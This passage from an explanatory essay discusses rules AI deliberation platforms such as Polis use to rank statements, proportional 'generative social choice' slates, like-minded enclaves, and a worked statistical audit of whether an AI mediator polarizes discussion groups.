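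The formula protects a minority only if the software puts its members in their own cluster. Suppose the same 100 people vote on many other statements, and the software instead divides them into two clusters of 50, each with 40 people from the original majority and 10 from the minority. Now 78 percent of each cluster agrees with A, for a product of .61, and A beats B.

Polis updates its clusters as votes arrive, starting from the previous result each time. In a study of 119 Polis conversations, Gelauff recalculated the clusters from the final votes alone. The number of clusters matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations, and was higher in 33 and lower in 9. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated numbers are better, but a convener who relies on the product should check whether the same statements win under several reasonable clusterings.

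A statement also needs voters before it can score well. When Polis chooses which statement to show next, it normally favors those that other people have agreed with. According to Gelauff, after ten votes a statement that everyone supports has 121 times the priority of one that everyone opposes, if the rest of the formula is equal for both. Because of this weighting, a minority's statement may do badly among the first few voters and then seldom reach the people who would support it. A software error removed the weighting between March 2025 and July 2026.

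*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) uses a different formula, ranking statements by their support in the participant segment that agrees least. A statement with 60 percent support in one segment and 95 percent in another ranks below one with 70 percent in both, even though multiplying its two support rates gives a higher score (.57 against .49). The paper also proposes an adjustable formula that ranges from overall support to this strict minimum. One intermediate setting weights segments by the square root of their size. In the example with clusters of 80 and 20, the larger cluster would then count twice as much as the smaller one instead of four times, and A would score .67 to B's .70.

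Such rules do not seem to favor vague statements. In data from Polis, as in the Habermas Machine experiments, Dong and colleagues found that ambiguous statements did not win over the opposing side. They suggest that concrete solutions may do more to bridge the two groups.

None of these rules helps much if all the participants lean the same way. Suppose they all favor strict limits on a chatbot and the clusters differ only on how to enforce them. If 90 percent of one cluster and 85 percent of the other supported an extreme statement, its score would be the product, .77. The score would be high because the minority that might have objected never took part.

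### A slate that represents people in proportion

A system can choose several conflicting statements instead of one for everybody, but the selection rule can still leave out a minority. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) points out that Polis's main list, which shows the comments with the most support, works like approval voting. If 80 people approve of one set of five comments and the other 20 approve of a different set, a list of five will include only the comments the 80 approve of.

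Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, propose a method that lets a language model write new statements but gives each part of the population its share of the slate. For n people and k statements, it works as follows:

1. Everyone describes their views in writing.
2. The model looks for the statement that a group of n/k people would rate most highly, judging each possible statement by the lowest rating in its group.
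3. The system adds this statement to the slate and assigns it to the n/k people with the highest predicted ratings.
4. It sets those people aside and repeats the process with everyone else until the slate is full.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. If 80 people share one view and 20 share another, and each side has a statement it would give the highest rating, the slate will have four statements for the larger side and one for the smaller.

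The method has a mathematical guarantee, which Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. For n people and k statements, it holds when people can be matched to statements in equal numbers, apart from rounding, so that no group of at least n/k people would all rate some possible statement θ or higher while all rating their assigned statements below θ. A large enough group that agrees on something therefore cannot be left out completely.

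This guarantees only that at least one member of the group gets a statement rated θ or higher. In the example, a group of 19 is too small to have any guarantee. The proof also assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly and always finds the best possible statement.

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) presents a later version of the method that relaxes that assumption. Its guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors get larger. It also limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements, and gives each opinion space in proportion to its support. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, nine-tenths of the text should express the majority's view.

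Fish and colleagues tested the original method on abortion policy. They used GPT-4o to turn the views of 100 Americans into a slate of five statements, then asked another 100 Americans to rate them. They assigned 20 of the raters to each statement to maximize the average rating, and 84 of the 100 felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. A slate that GPT-4o wrote when asked directly did nearly as well, with 78. The pilot shows that a short slate can represent most people well, but gives only modest evidence that the more elaborate method improves on simply asking the model.

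Evidence from other platforms and methods also supports proportional selection. In a randomized trial with a nationally representative sample, *The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) found that participants judged summaries from an algorithm based on social choice theory to represent their concerns better than Polis's summaries. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) reports that a proportionality requirement significantly increased the number of people who approved of at least one of eight selected comments. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) also found strong gains in representation. The last two studies used data from Remesh, a platform similar to Polis.

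All these studies measured representation. No controlled experiment seems to have tested whether group-informed consensus or generative social choice reduces polarization, and there is reason to expect that a proportional slate sometimes won't. If a group splits nine to one, a slate with nine-tenths of its text on the majority's side gives readers more arguments for the view most of them already hold, which can polarize the group even though the slate represents opinion accurately. A complete summary can have the same effect. A slate meant to inform officials about public opinion should be proportional, but a briefing with the best arguments on each side may better protect people who will read it before they decide.

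The system's use of language model predictions in place of people's votes raises a further difficulty. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions, where deep disagreement makes a fair and transparent procedure necessary, but could improve the informal discussion around them. For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on each other's statements as well as the generated slate, and that organizers adopt the slate only if no participant's statement reveals a violation of the guarantee.

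### The objection that safeguards impose moderation

Sunstein, who developed much of the argument against like-minded discussion, does not think the middle of an opinion scale is necessarily the right place to end up. He believes that group polarization probably fueled the antislavery movement, and that whether extremism is bad depends on what the extremists want. A safeguard against polarization that kept pulling such a movement back toward average opinion would have done harm.

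This objection applies more to some safeguards than others. Private ballots and independent first answers make it easier to see what people think when nobody is watching, and they don't favor any position. Balanced briefings and adding missing viewpoints introduce arguments, so a developer can use them to push people toward the middle, deliberately or not. One protection is to judge a safeguard by whether people heard relevant arguments and could answer freely, without setting a target for P. If a well-informed group still moves away from the middle in private ballots, the system should report that result without trying to change it.

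A more serious problem with mixed groups is that people with less status, such as women and cultural minorities in Sunstein's examples, often speak less and have less influence. Like-minded groups, which Sunstein calls enclaves, may be the only places where such people can develop their views before defending them to others. *Talking with like-minded people*, by Himmelroos, Rapeli and Grönlund, likewise describes enclaves as protected spaces that can make it easier for people less prepared for political disagreement to take part.

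*Deliberative democracy and inequality* (Karpowitz, Raphael and Hammond, 2009) argues for including enclaves of disempowered people within larger civic forums. In its case studies, participants could gain political knowledge and trust, consider diverse viewpoints without polarizing, and persuade outsiders that their deliberations were legitimate. Case studies can show that this is possible but not how often it happens. The Finnish experiment with discussion rules adds controlled evidence that like-minded groups need not polarize if someone runs the discussion well.

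The committee in Winterthur is a small example of what enclaves contribute. Of the 17 projects it chose through deliberation, seven were funded mainly because of the like-minded round and three mainly because of the mixed one. The rest would have won on the members' individual votes anyway. Decisions in the like-minded round also matched younger members' votes more closely, but this result was barely significant and was one of several comparisons.

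Enclaves carry the risk that safeguards are meant to reduce, and Sunstein warns that the same process also strengthens hate groups. He proposes letting people talk among themselves without cutting them off from everyone else. An AI platform could let an enclave write its own statement, pass it unchanged to a mixed group that includes some of the enclave's members, and collect private ratings after each stage. Suppose an enclave moves from .30 to .20 and returns to .28 after the mixed discussion. Its P is .10 after the first stage but only .02 overall. If the enclave instead stays at .20 after hearing the best objections, that is some evidence that its members base their view on reasons that withstand objections, although hearing opposing arguments sometimes just hardens people's opinions.

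The platform's operator still has to decide which groups get an enclave. No formula can settle that, so the operator should publish its decision and reasons.

### How to audit a system

Since most of these safeguards lack a direct test, a developer should measure whether a system polarizes the groups that will use it. An audit could work like this:

1. Choose the questions, the response scale and its neutral point in advance.
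2. Ask for everyone's private views, then form groups with different starting majorities.
3. Randomly assign the groups of each kind to discuss with the AI or without it. Keep the time, topic and briefing the same.
4. Ask everyone for their private views again, including those who left early.
5. Calculate P and H for every group, and report the final means as well.

Without comparison groups that have no AI, a developer might blame or credit the AI for a shift that discussion alone would have produced. It also helps to have some people answer twice without any discussion, because Goyal and colleagues found that views converged even in their control groups.

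The vTaiwan workshop on AI regulation, also described in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*, included votes before and after the discussion, but its 44 participants had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. Its "Polarisation Index" also measures spread (the standard deviation divided by the range of the scale) rather than group polarization, so a group that unites at one extreme counts as less polarized.

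In a hypothetical audit, 24 groups of five discuss whether a chatbot should refuse to give medical advice. Half of the groups use an AI mediator. In each half, six groups start out leaning toward refusal and six start out leaning equally strongly against it.

| Groups | Initial leaning | Change in mean | P | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | Toward refusal | +.10 | .10 | .06 |
| With AI | Against refusal | −.02 | .02 | .06 |
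| Without AI | Toward refusal | +.02 | .02 | .01 |
| Without AI | Against refusal | −.02 | .02 | .01 |

The mean P is .06 with the AI and .02 without it. Suppose the P of groups in the same row varies with a standard deviation of .05. The standard error of the difference between the two arms is then

.05 × √(1/12 + 1/12) = .020

The difference of .04 is a warning sign but not a firm result, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about .08. If the true difference is .04, an audit of this size would find a statistically significant effect only about half the time. The developer would need about 25 groups in each arm to raise that chance to 80 percent.

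Comparing groups with different starting majorities shows a drift toward refusal that the mean P does not. With the AI, the groups drifted .04 toward refusal in addition to polarizing by .06, but they did not drift without it. A developer who tested only groups that leaned toward refusal would have estimated the AI's effect on polarization at .08, twice the estimate from both kinds of group together. As in the earlier example about jokes on religion, agreement rose along with polarization.

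The calculation uses the 12 groups in each arm rather than the 60 people because five people who discuss a question together hear the same arguments and influence each other. If one persuasive member moves the other four, the developer has observed the outcome of only one discussion. The random assignment also applied to whole groups.

Treating people as independent would make the result look more certain than it is. If a fifth of the variation in people's shifts comes from differences between groups, the 60 people in each arm provide about as much information as 33 independent people would. Ignoring this would give a standard error of .015 instead of .020, and the same difference would appear to be 2.6 standard errors, which most researchers would consider convincing.

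Gelauff deals with this problem in the Polis data by resampling whole conversations rather than individual votes. The study also shows how one large group can dominate a total, since a single conversation supplied half of the statements that conveners added during conversations. Majorities supported 81.6 percent of these statements when Gelauff pooled them all, but 75.6 percent when every conversation counted equally. An audit should likewise give each group one P, whatever its size, and report how P varies across groups.

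Running a simulated panel a thousand times with one model and one prompt gives a precise result for that setup only. To draw conclusions about simulated panels in general, the audit must also vary the models, prompts and questions. To test whether a particular safeguard works, with people or with agents, the audit needs an additional arm that uses the same AI system without the safeguard.
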